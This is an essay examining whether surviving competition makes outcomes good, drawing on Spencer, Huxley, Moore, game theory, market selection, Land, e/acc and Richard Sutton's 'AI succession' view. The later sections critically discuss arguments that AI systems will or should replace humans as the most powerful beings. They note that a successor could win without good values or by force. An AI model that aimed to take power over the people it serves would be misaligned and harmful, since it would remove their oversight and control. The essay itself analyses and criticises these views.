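# Whether surviving competition can be a criterion of good outcomes

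## What it would mean to judge outcomes by what survives

A recurring idea in ethics and politics, here called the survival criterion, is that whatever survives competition, whether an animal, firm, custom or state, is good, or more likely to be good, because it survives. Readers usually associate this idea with the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, but defenders of free markets and of inherited customs have also used versions of it. Critics answer that competition rewards even cruelty and waste when they help competitors win, and that competitors with powerful enough technology may destroy one another along with whatever they were competing for.

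A tumour can survive competition, but nobody would call it a good outcome. Cells in a healthy body divide faster when tissue needs repair and slow down once the repair is complete. In cancer, that control fails, and some lines of cells multiply so fast that they crowd out the normal ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, classed this growth as literal natural selection among cells. The cancerous line differs from its neighbours, passes the difference on to its daughter cells and leaves more of them than its neighbours do, so it wins the competition inside the body for as long as the body lives.

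### Three readings of the claim

How much the tumour example weakens the survival criterion depends on what the criterion claims. On the definitional reading, it is a claim about what "good" means or what goodness consists in. A doctor can say without contradiction that the tumour outlasted the healthy tissue and that this was bad, so "good" does not mean "persistent". A defender might reply that goodness consists in persistence in the way that heat consists in molecular motion, a fact that the meaning of the word would not reveal. This version avoids the argument about meaning, but it still has to fit people's considered judgements about clear cases, and a survivor that nearly everyone judges bad on reflection counts against it.

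In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) traced the appeal of the definitional reading to a confusion between two senses of "fittest". Darwin's theory concerns only the survival of the "fittest to survive". If the earth cooled and a species that people consider far lower than themselves outlasted them, the theory would explain that equally well. The biologist Daniel McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, adds that even if nature somehow had values, humans would not be logically obliged to adopt them.

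Someone who takes the evidential reading concedes all this. On that reading, goodness is something else, perhaps happiness or justice, and persistence is only a sign of it. Moore found no fallacy here but thought the reading nearly useless, because one must first settle what is good, and would then hardly need evolution as a guide to it. This seems too quick. A buyer may know what a safe ladder is, have no way to test one, and sensibly take forty years of steady sales as a sign of safety. To refute the evidential reading, one would have to find that survivors are no better, by a standard fixed beforehand, than the things they displaced. One tumour cannot show that, since a useful sign may sometimes mislead. It would take a tally of cases, or an account of how the competition works that explains why winners should be no better. The tally is hard to make because the losers are often no longer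 around to inspect.

The instrumental reading is more modest still. Whatever one values must persist to be realised, so survival limits what is worth aiming at. Moore allowed evolutionary theory this "humble, ancillary" role, as a guide to what people can attain and by what means. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* starts from a related assumption about the very long term, that good futures need agents with good values to hold at least a decent share of power. He grants that this is not obvious, and he treats power and goodness as separate concepts, so the assumption does not imply the definitional reading. The instrumental claim gives no way to rank outcomes, because a cruel custom needs to persist as much as a kind one does.

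The survival criterion is most open to objection over how long it requires a thing to last, and against which rivals. A concert is worth hearing though it ends in two hours. A national park survives because a law shields it from competition for the land, which it would lose in an open auction. These cases refute any strong version of the criterion, on which valuable things must be able to beat every rival, but they don't refute the thin version, on which a thing has to last long enough to do its good.

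### What selection requires

All three readings assume some process that sorts survivors from the rest. Selection here means a change in a population that occurs because some heritable or copied variants persist or spread more than others. Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

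He did not specify how inheritance works, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the total, though neither takes anything from the other. Selection is therefore broader than competition, because a variant can come to dominate a population without competing. It is also narrower than survival, because some things survive by luck. Carlsmith's examples of competition range from evolution and war to rivalry among firms, but exclude contests decided by chance alone.

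Wolves meet the conditions easily. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. Firms meet the conditions more loosely. They differ in how they price, lend or manage. Profitable firms expand and insolvent ones close, and practices spread as staff change jobs, firms open branches and rivals imitate each other. Ideas also vary, and people repeat some versions more than others, but unlike wolves passing on leg length, people often change an idea deliberately as they pass it on.

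Whether these looser cases count is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists the spread of "memes", or units of culture, among the cases that an exact statement of the conditions should decide, and critics have challenged Lewontin's statement on several grounds. One objection, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, applies directly to firms. Suppose careful lenders attract more imitators on average, and those imitators are on average careful themselves. Careful lending may still fail to spread if the lenders with many imitators are copied poorly and the lenders who are copied faithfully have few imitators. So a profitable practice need not become common. Anyone who claims that a market has selected for some virtue has to show that other firms copied it faithfully, as well as that it was profitable.

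### Fitness and success need a setting

Fitness is the rate at which a variant persists or spreads in a given environment, so it depends partly on that environment. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let molecules of RNA copy themselves in a test tube. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so starting from equal numbers, the mutant would lead by about four to one within nine minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, and the mutant lost its advantage even though it had not changed. Chemotherapy uses the same fact by adding a drug to a tumour's surroundings that specifically attacks dividing cells.

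The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) that which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and if it warmed enough, only tropical jungle creatures could live along the Thames. In an 1890 letter, reproduced in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he had complained that many people take "fittest" to mean "best", when selection may work "towards degradation". His example was the epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals.

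The word "success" causes the same trouble less obviously. McShea argues that it is a value word, and that anyone who uses it needs to supply a standard. He imagines a species that thrives by squandering resources and wiping out its rivals, leaving its surroundings depleted. It survives and keeps expanding, yet most people would hesitate to call it successful, because of values that have nothing to do with the process that produced it. Of six possible sources for a standard, he thinks only two are usable in a study of evolution: the preferences that humans broadly share, and what nature "values", a metaphor for whatever the evolutionary process tends to promote. He warns that success in this second sense could be miserable by human standards.

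Even the metaphorical standard can't be used to judge outcomes until someone specifies a unit and a time span. The largest number of cell types in any animal has risen over the whole history of animals, but the number of skull bones has sometimes fallen among vertebrates. Whether evolution "values" complexity therefore depends on which measure and period one looks at. McShea also warns against reading much into record-holders. As the number of groups in a population grows, the most extreme group tends to become more extreme because there are more draws from the same distribution, so a maximum can rise without any force driving it up. The richest firm in a growing economy could likewise be richer than any before it without competition having improved firms in general.

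McShea's most common complaint is that writers switch standards of success without noticing. For example, a writer first counts population growth as human success, then counts later efforts at population control as further success. McShea adds that success by one standard is not evidence of success by another. That is right as a point about logic, but two things with no logical connection can still occur together, as smoke and fire do, and the evidential reading requires only that. His argument puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the connection, but it doesn't show that no one can meet it.

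### Why a stable outcome need not be the best one

Simple games show exactly why some connections fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the left player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

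A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Competition of this kind is negative-sum, meaning that it leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative would.

Defection can spread without anyone reasoning about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which members of a large population meet at random, each with a fixed strategy, and leave copies in proportion to their payoffs. If a share *p* of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3*p* on average and a defector gets 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The defector therefore gets 1 + *p* more, whatever the value of *p*. If 90% of the population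 cooperates at first, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6, and after one round of copying the cooperators' share falls to 84%. Their share keeps shrinking towards zero, and the average payoff falls towards 1. This holds for single meetings between strangers; when the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can be advantageous.

In the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, two animals of the same species compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it is hurt or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats from any attack and shares the prize with another dove. Suppose the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, which averages to −3.

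If a share *h* of the population plays hawk, hawks average −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*), which is 4 − 7*h*, and doves average 2 − 2*h*. The two averages are equal when *h* is 0.4. Hawks do better than doves below that share, so they spread, and worse above it, so they decline. When 30% of the population are hawks, for example, hawks average 1.9 and doves average 1.4. At 50%, hawks average 0.5 and doves average 1. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks, where everyone averages 1.2. Everyone would average 2 if all were doves, but an all-dove population cannot last, because the first hawk to appear would get 4 from nearly every meeting.

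Maynard Smith called such a resting point an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Write π(*x* | *y*) for the payoff to strategy *x* against strategy *y*. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ | σ) is greater than π(μ | σ), or the two are equal and π(σ | μ) is greater than π(μ | μ). Suppose σ plays hawk 40% of the time. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so σ must meet the second condition. Against a pure hawk, σ earns −1.2 where another hawk would earn −3, and against a pure dove it earns 2.8 where another dove would earn 2. σ also earns more against any other mixture than that mixture earns against itself, so it is evolutionarily stable. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

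The stable share of hawks is the prize divided by the injury cost. Halving the prize from 4 to 2 lowers that share to 20%, the case that Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* plots for students. Keeping the prize at 4 and halving the injury cost to 5 instead raises the share to 80% and lowers the average payoff to 0.4. Each fight does less harm, but there are so many more fights that everyone ends up with a lower payoff. These results don't show that stable outcomes are generally bad, only that a stable outcome need not be the best one, even when measured by the game's own payoffs.

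### Levels of selection

The tumour's cells outcompete other cells but harm the body they belong to. Biologists describe this as a conflict between levels of selection, where a level is the kind of unit (a cell, an animal, a group, a firm, a state) whose differing success drives the change. Lewontin's conditions apply at any level, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. He described a gene variant in house mice that is under selection at three levels at once. It spreads among sperm because it gets into more than its share of a male's sperm. It is selected against among mice because those that inherit two copies die or are sterile. It is also selected against among populations, because where it causes sterility, a small population may come to carry nothing else and die out. What counts as "the" survivor therefore depends on which level someone picks. Lewontin was cautious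 about how much higher-level selection explains, and wrote in 1970 that direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual was almost entirely missing.

Once the unit, environment and time span of an actual competition are clear, two questions remain. The first is whether the survivors tend to be good by a standard that doesn't refer to survival. The second is whether the selection can continue, or whether it favours traits that destroy the population or the conditions the competition depends on. Answering one question does not settle the other, since the hawks and doves can persist indefinitely with a poor average payoff, while a tumour's success ordinarily ends when its host dies.

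## From Spencer to effective accelerationism: calling good what evolution favours

Herbert Spencer was confident that competition produced better people and would continue until it had created a peaceful society in which nobody needed to win at another's expense. He first argued this in *Social Statics* (1851), eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and did so again, more systematically, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879).

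### Spencer's argument against poor relief

Spencer argued that a predator that kills an old or sickly grazing animal spares it slow starvation, feeds itself and leaves room for the young. The remaining herd is better suited to its surroundings and so, he claimed, happier. He saw the same "stern discipline" at work among people. The hunger of the unskilled artisan, the losses of the sick labourer and the struggles of widows and orphans looked cruel taken individually, but he thought they served humanity as a whole.

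He had two reasons for thinking so. One was that hardship removed people who coped badly. England's poor law taxed householders to support the destitute, and he claimed that this encouraged the reckless to have children while making it harder for prudent people to afford theirs. The other was that hardship taught people to work steadily and to give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later. Relief interrupted the training, so people would have to go through the pain again. This second process changes individuals during their own lives, so it isn't selection. It improves later generations only if children acquire what their parents learned. Spencer believed they could inherit it biologically, a view later geneticists rejected.

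Spencer also argued that poor relief could not reduce total suffering even in the short run. He reasoned that if a collector takes the price of a loaf from a taxpayer, whoever would have earned that money as wages goes without bread. But the pauper spends the money too, and the baker earns it. The tax moves labour from luxuries to bread, which may well reduce hunger overall.

The words of Spencer's that critics quote most come from a chapter against public health laws. He wrote there that if people are not "sufficiently complete to live", "it is best they should die". In the same passage he granted that human sympathy might properly soften the process. He objected to compulsion, partly because he thought that voluntary giving strengthened sympathy and taxation weakened it. He approved of private help for people ruined by accident or fraud, and even of a second chance for a spendthrift who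 had suffered enough to learn from it. James Fieser, in a textbook chapter on evolutionary ethics, distinguishes this refusal to intervene from later proposals to remove the "unfit" by force. He adds that Spencer came to recognise a duty of "positive beneficence" towards the sick, the poor and the isolated.

Even in 1851, then, Spencer defended early deaths as a means to later happiness. That makes his claim partly empirical, and one of his own examples counts against it. He cited rising deaths from smallpox after the Vaccination Act of 1840 as evidence that such legislation fails. In 1980, after decades of government vaccination campaigns, the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. Inherited resistance to smallpox no longer gives anyone an advantage, so any resistance the earlier deaths spread brought no lasting benefit. Spencer expected private effort to make towns healthier,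 but he still wrote as if each person had to fit fixed conditions. Drains and vaccines change those conditions much faster than deaths change a population.

### Whether Spencer defined "good" as "more evolved"

*The Data of Ethics* starts from conduct, which Spencer understood as acts adjusted to ends. A single-celled animal swims at random until it meets food or something eats it. A rotifer, a slightly more complex water animal, can draw food towards itself and hold on to a fixed object. An elephant finds food from far away, breaks off branches to reach it and defends itself with its tusks. Spencer thought better adjustment of acts to ends increased the amount of life, which he measured by multiplying its length by its breadth. An oyster may live longer than a cuttlefish, but it does far less in that time. He ranked human societies in the same way, placing the "civilised" above the "savage"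 as more evolved.

An animal's acts can also serve its offspring, and can help or obstruct its neighbours. A hawk that feeds its young by killing small birds succeeds at their expense. Spencer inferred that conduct reaches its highest form only when each creature can live fully without preventing others from doing the same, and that it is better still when they help one another. Among humans, that would require permanent peace. The end point of his ethics therefore excludes the predatory struggle that readers associate with him.

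Spencer then argued that people call a thing good when it serves its end, as a good knife cuts and a good umbrella keeps off the rain. They call conduct good when it serves the life of the person acting, of that person's children or of other people. Since he held that evolution also moves towards conduct that serves all three, he concluded that the more evolved conduct is the conduct people call good.

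Spencer departed from the definitional reading when he noticed that he had assumed life to be worth living. A pessimist who thinks that life brings more pain than pleasure would condemn whatever prolongs it. According to Spencer, the pessimist and the optimist still agree that the test is whether life brings more pleasure than pain. If cuts and bruises felt pleasant and left people better able to work, he argued, nobody would condemn assault. He concluded that conduct is good or bad according to the total pleasure and pain it causes.

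In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore found both views in Spencer and thought Spencer had never properly separated them. In his early chapters, Spencer argues that certain conduct is more evolved and then says it has gained "ethical sanction", without arguing for the step between. In the later ones, he treats evolution as good only if it brings pleasure. Moore suspected that even there Spencer gave survival some value of its own, because he held that conduct is better if it produces more life and if life contains more pleasure than pain.

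That is not consistent hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. Suppose one way of living gives a person eighty years, each worth 1 unit of pleasure, and another gives forty equally active years, each worth 3. A hedonist prefers the second because it contains 120 units of pleasure rather than 80, but Spencer's two conditions favour the first because it contains more life and is pleasant on balance.

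Moore nevertheless took Spencer's main view to be that pleasure is the sole good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. On this evidential reading, Spencer needed evidence that more evolved lives are more pleasant, but he did not supply it. Moore also objected to treating evolution as a law with a direction, because under other conditions Darwin's theory would predict decline or extinction. Even if someone established that creatures had become happier as they evolved, that would not show that the trend will continue.

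### The label "social Darwinism"

William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, made a similar case in the United States. In *The Challenge of Facts*, an essay from the 1880s, he claimed that societies must choose either liberty, inequality and the survival of the fittest, or equality without liberty and the survival of the unfittest. In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), he wrote that a drunkard in the gutter is where he ought to be. But he was just as hostile to manufacturers who got rich behind protective tariffs, and he opposed his country's conquest of the Philippines. He did not accept winning by political favour or by force as proof of merit. His standard was success under particular rules, and he could not defend those rules by pointing to who succeeded under them.

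The historian Richard Hofstadter made "social Darwinism" a familiar term with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which presented Spencer and Sumner as leading defenders of unrestrained business competition. Robert Bannister replied in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth in Anglo-American Social Thought* (1979) that the label was largely its opponents' creation, that hardly anyone had claimed it, and that few businessmen had defended their fortunes by appeal to Darwin. Bannister's case about the label is persuasive. Spencer had his main argument before Darwin published, and much of it concerned learning rather than natural selection. But some people did use evolution to justify the victors. Moore wrote in 1903 that people took the displacement of Native Americans as a sign that "higher" races outlive lower ones, and added drily, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill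 us."

### Huxley's lecture

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent public defender, gave his answer in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, published as *Evolution and Ethics*. He began by arguing that the struggle for existence had produced pain along with every other capacity, and that the pain was greatest in human beings, the most highly organised of animals. Humans had also won their place partly through cunning and ferocity, but these qualities became vices in settled societies, which punished people for acting on them.

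Huxley next distinguished two questions that the phrase "ethics of evolution" confuses, how people came to have moral feelings and why they should prefer good conduct to bad. Evolution may explain how moral feelings arose, but it explains the feelings of the thief and the murderer equally well, so the explanation cannot be a reason to prefer kindness to theft. He then argued that "fittest" does not mean "best", because in a colder world the fittest organisms might be lichens.

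He proposed that ethics should work against the struggle. In his view, a society makes moral progress when its members restrain themselves, help their neighbours and try to make as many people as possible fit to survive, instead of leaving survival to those who are already fittest. In an introductory essay added in 1894, he compared this to gardening. A gardener keeps out weeds and frost to grow plants that would otherwise lose to the local vegetation, and the garden reverts to its wild state if the gardener stops.

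An obvious objection to Huxley is that humans are part of nature and that natural processes produced their sympathy. Huxley accepted this and compared morality to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the machine but restrains the rest of it. If sympathy helps groups survive, ethics may work against one kind of selection while benefiting from another. This weakens his picture of a war between ethics and nature, but not his main point, because he was choosing between the products of evolution by a standard that evolution had not supplied.

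### Moore's open question and the naturalist reply

Moore wanted to show that no discovery about evolution could replace such a standard. His general argument, from earlier in *Principia Ethica*, applies to any proposed definition of "good". If "good" meant "more evolved", anyone who understood the words would know that more evolved conduct is good, just as they know that bachelors are unmarried. But a person can understand the words and still wonder whether more evolved conduct is good, so the question is open and the definition fails. Moore called the mistake of identifying goodness with a property of this kind the "naturalistic fallacy".

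Philosophers who hold that moral properties are natural ones reply that goodness could be a natural property in the way that water is H₂O. Before modern chemistry, people could understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O. *Ethical naturalism* (Sturgeon, 2006) points out that Moore assumed two words can pick out the same property only if they mean the same thing. His open question therefore refutes the claim that "good" means "favoured by evolution", but not the claim that goodness turns out to be the property of being favoured by evolution.

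According to a view that Daniel Muñoz attributes to the philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink, a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, much as H₂O regulates the use of "water". On this view, if reproductive success somehow regulated the use of "good", then goodness would be reproductive success, even if speakers believed otherwise.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment to challenge this answer. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* describes it as a revived version of Moore's argument, and Tristram McPherson ranks the two together as the most influential challenges to realist accounts of what moral words mean. In the version that *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) discusses, the word "right" tracks good consequences on Earth, while on an otherwise similar planet it tracks obedience to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly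 the rule that one should act only on principles everyone could follow. On the causal theory, the two populations never contradict each other, because they are talking about different properties. Yet they seem to disagree about what to do. Visitors to a planet where "water" referred to some other clear liquid would feel no such disagreement.

The case carries over easily to Spencer. Imagine that one community's word "good" tracks whatever leaves the most descendants, while another's tracks the relief of suffering. They argue over whether to feed a widow who is past having children and has no family to help. If each side's word refers to its own property, both sides speak truly, and the theory cannot explain what they are arguing about. The philosopher Janice Dowell has replied, as Muñoz reports, that intuitions about the meanings of words in an imaginary language are not evidence for anything.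 This may be right about the semantics, but it doesn't help the two communities decide whether to feed the widow. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a similar problem, that a visitor who knew all the facts about "good" in both languages could still ask which set of facts to consult when acting.

An older defence holds that "good" always depends on the kind of thing in question. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* traces this view to the philosopher Peter Geach, and Spencer's examples of knives and umbrellas suggest it too. The standards for a good knife differ from those for a good pianist, and perhaps a good human life is one that goes well for the kind of creature a human is. Biology might then help to settle what is good. But the standard would be how well a creature lives as a member of its kind, and a flourishing animal may belong to a species that is about to be displaced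 by a hardier one. So Geach's approach can explain goodness in natural terms without making survival the criterion.

Moore proved less than he claimed, but the view he attacked, that goodness is whatever evolution favours, still has a problem. Anyone who holds it must either count tumours and parasites as good or explain why they are exceptions, usually by appealing to a separate standard such as health or happiness.

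### Survival as a source of values

The philosopher Stephen Pepper thought critics had dismissed survival as a criterion of good too quickly. In *Survival Value*, Pepper (1969) objected to the complaint that "survival of the fittest" means only "survival of the survivors", because it leaves out the process, in which living things persist through their capacity to adapt. He also rejected Bertrand Russell's argument that ants outnumber people and are no better for it, since no serious defender of survival had proposed judging by population size.

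Pepper's own argument begins with a thirsty animal, whose need sets a standard by which acts that get it water are correct and other acts are mistakes. He called anything that sorts acts or objects in this way a "selective system", and he counted natural selection as another. It produced people's needs and drives, and it removes cultures that fail to adapt. He concluded that human values have two sources, satisfaction and survival, which can conflict, and that in an emergency people may have to give up much satisfaction to survive.

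The comparison fails because natural selection has no needs to satisfy. Thirst sets a standard because an animal suffers until it drinks. When a population adapts or dies out, only individuals gain and lose. This leaves the instrumental reading of Pepper's case, which includes the useful warning that a society attending only to present satisfaction may lose the conditions that make satisfaction possible.

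Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values*, which Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin wrote in 1993 and revised in 2001, goes further and adopts survival as the primary value. It accepts that nobody can derive values from facts about nature, but describes selection as an implicit preference for the states of affairs it leaves in place over those it removes. Once reproduction is included, the primary value becomes fitness, which the paper defines as the probability that one's genes or memes will still exist in future generations.

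They predict that a lineage that stops changing will die out. This relies on the "Red Queen" principle that a lineage must keep changing because its competitors do. From this they infer that intelligence, organisation and control over the world will continually grow. The prediction is plausible for many competing species, but continual growth does not follow from it, because a lineage can also keep up by becoming simpler, as many parasites have done.

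The claim that the ultimate good is the continuation of evolution itself relies on the word "preference". But being selected doesn't make something better, just as large stones aren't better than sand because a sieve keeps them. Principia Cybernetica Web offers a better argument when it connects fitness to happiness. Natural selection shaped people to enjoy food, safety, love and company because these helped their ancestors to leave descendants, so happiness is a sign that people are meeting their evolved needs. The site uses this connection to reject a world of people made blissful by opioids, on the ground that it could not last.

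That example leaves out the hard case, in which happiness and fitness conflict permanently. Suppose that the drugged world were stable, or that a miserable population could outlast a happy one indefinitely. Both outcomes would count as good under the authors' primary value. They already admit a milder conflict, since genes can incline people to greed and aggression, and they hope that shared codes of conduct will overcome these tendencies. They propose to find such codes by measuring which features of societies go with the happiness of their members. This method is sensible, and it does not consider how long a society has lasted. They report that the resulting list resembles the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

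### Nick Land and intelligence that improves itself

The British philosopher Nick Land dropped the link to human happiness. In *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog post, he attacked the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He predicted that an intelligence that uses its abilities to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal. Any competitive setting would then select for minds whose only real purpose is to become more intelligent.

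Even if this correctly predicts which minds will dominate, someone who cares about music or children could take it as terrible news. In *Will-to-Think* (2014), Land tried to connect the prediction to what people should want. He argued that a superior mind would answer any problem better than people can, so creating one should come first, whatever one's problems are. This is his best argument because it appeals to goals people already have. But it assumes that the superior mind would work on their problems, when the kind of mind Land predicts would be busy improving itself.

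The prediction also has a weakness, because an agent that wants something else can improve itself first and pursue its goal later, and its behaviour puts it at no disadvantage in the meantime. Land can reply that the competition never ends, so "later" never comes. A general argument about intelligence cannot show whether this is true, because it depends on how the competition works.

Land, unlike Spencer or Sumner, accepted the name "social Darwinism". In *Hell-Baked* (2015) he argued that people and everything they value came out of a process of merciless elimination, and that they deceive themselves if they think they have left it. Much of the historical claim is true, but it doesn't justify the process. Surgeons learned much of their craft by treating the wounded in wars, and that is no reason to start a war. Passage Press reissued many posts from Land's blog as a book, *Xenosystems*,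 in 2024, bringing them to readers who had not followed it. The economist Robin Hanson has also taken up the label, in "Neo Social Darwinism", for a view about customs that has little to do with Land's.

### Effective accelerationism and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement in favour of faster technological growth. Two of its founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that July under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding the chip company Extropic.

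The tenets rest on the claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. This claim draws on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by an energy source may organise itself. On this view, life captures and converts energy in this way, intelligent life does it better, and a civilisation spread across the stars would do it best. The tenets call this tendency the "will of the universe" and propose following it. They also disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

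The mathematics behind the word "exponentially" is a theorem that the chemist Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. It compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp[(*W* − Δ*F*) / *kT*]

Here *W* is the work an outside force does on a system, Δ*F* is the change in the system's free energy, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The difference *W* − Δ*F* is the energy the process wastes as heat. If it wastes 5*kT*, the process is about 148 times as likely as its reversal. This is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble.

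The theorem does not imply that a process that wastes more energy is more likely than a different process that wastes less. The likelihood of each future also depends on where matter starts, how easily it can reach each state and what barriers lie in between. Mars, for example, has sunlight and minerals but, as far as anyone knows, no cities. England's own comparisons include terms of this kind. The prediction that the universe favours large civilisations therefore goes well beyond the equation.

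Even if the prediction were correct, it would not support the value claim. A fire in a library turns free energy into heat far faster than the readers do, but that does not make the fire better. The word "will" links the prediction to the value claim in the tenets, because it suggests that someone wants the outcome. In Spencer's day, Moore described the same step as the belief that the side nature is working on is the good side.

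The case for growth is stronger when it rests on human welfare than on the idea that the universe favours it. Over the past two centuries, people have used far more energy while living longer and escaping hunger in growing numbers. A civilisation with more energy and more than one home can also survive disasters that would end a smaller one. These arguments treat growth as a means, so they would no longer support it if it stopped serving anyone's welfare, a limit that disappears when growth is the only thing valued.

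The tenets contain one claim that, if true, would connect what evolution favours with what is good. The claim is that nobody need worry about creating "zombie" intelligences, which act cleverly and feel nothing, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over them. This is a clear form of the evidential reading, since selection would preserve what matters. The tenets include no evidence for the claim. If an unconscious system could do the same work with less energy, it would win by the tenets' own account of what selection favours.

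### Richard Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to physics. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a conference in Shanghai in 2023, he argued that AI systems will eventually replace humans as the most powerful beings, and that people should prepare for this without fear.

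He still defended the view in September 2025, when he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument for the prediction. He argued that no government or other body speaks for humanity and can decide how the world should run, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Each step is somewhat plausible, but the last is weaker than it looks. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the most intelligent humans do not generally govern the rest, because power also depends on institutions, numbers and who trusts whom.

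If all four steps hold, succession will happen, but people may still regret it. Doctors do not treat death as a goal even though everyone now alive will die. Sutton also claims that succession would be something to be proud of. He described it to Patel as a major transition in the history of the universe, from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that others design. He suggested that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

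Sutton's best defence, and a serious one, is the comparison with offspring. Most parents don't think it a tragedy that their children will replace them, become more capable than they were and hold different opinions. Anyone who demands that the future belong forever to people exactly like today's is asking for something no earlier generation got. But parents are glad about their children because they hope the children will be happy and decent, try to bring them up that way, and don't expect them to take over by force. Sutton accepts much of this. He told Patel that people should try to give AI systems good values, as they do with children, and that he would want the change to be voluntary. His picture is attractive because of those two conditions, but a successor could win the competition without meeting either of them.

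## Surviving firms and traders: what market competition rewards

The evidential reading is most plausible for markets, because a firm usually has to give other people something they want to survive. A baker stays open if customers pay more for the bread than the flour, rent and wages cost. Customers think the bread is worth at least its price, and the costs roughly match what other businesses would have paid for the same flour and labour. So a bakery that has lasted thirty years has probably made something worth more than what went into it. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson found some support for this in a 2008 study of American plants making simple goods such as bread, ice and ready-mixed concrete. Plants that got more output from the same inputs were less likely to close, but so were plants with strong demand for their products.

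This argument assumes that firms survive because they are profitable, and that they are profitable because they benefit people. Either assumption can fail.

### How profitable conduct spreads without planning

Economics textbooks of the 1940s assumed that firms choose whatever maximises profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) replied that no manager facing an uncertain future can know which choice that is. He thought economists could still predict how an industry would change, because only profitable firms survive, whatever their managers were thinking.

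He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be the next day, though no traveller planned a route. Likewise, if wages rise, every employer may truthfully tell a researcher that he has not changed his workforce. But firms that already used less labour per machine will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour.

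Alchian then added people who try to succeed. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up on prices, and sometimes find something better by copying it badly. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

Alchian was careful about how much survival proves. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race. It may also have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping once the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have led the whole time by chance alone. A company's survival for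 a century is therefore weak evidence of good management until one knows how many companies started and what risks they took.

### Friedman's claim and Winter's objection

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that mainstream economists have often taken Alchian's paper as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Milton Friedman made that stronger claim himself in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He compared firms to expert billiard players, who make shots as if they had calculated the angles, though they haven't. They wouldn't be experts if they couldn't get much the same result some other way. Similarly, he argued, a business whose conduct happens to match profit maximisation will prosper and expand, while one whose conduct does not will lose resources unless someone outside keeps it going. He concluded that economists may treat surviving firms as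 if they maximised profit.

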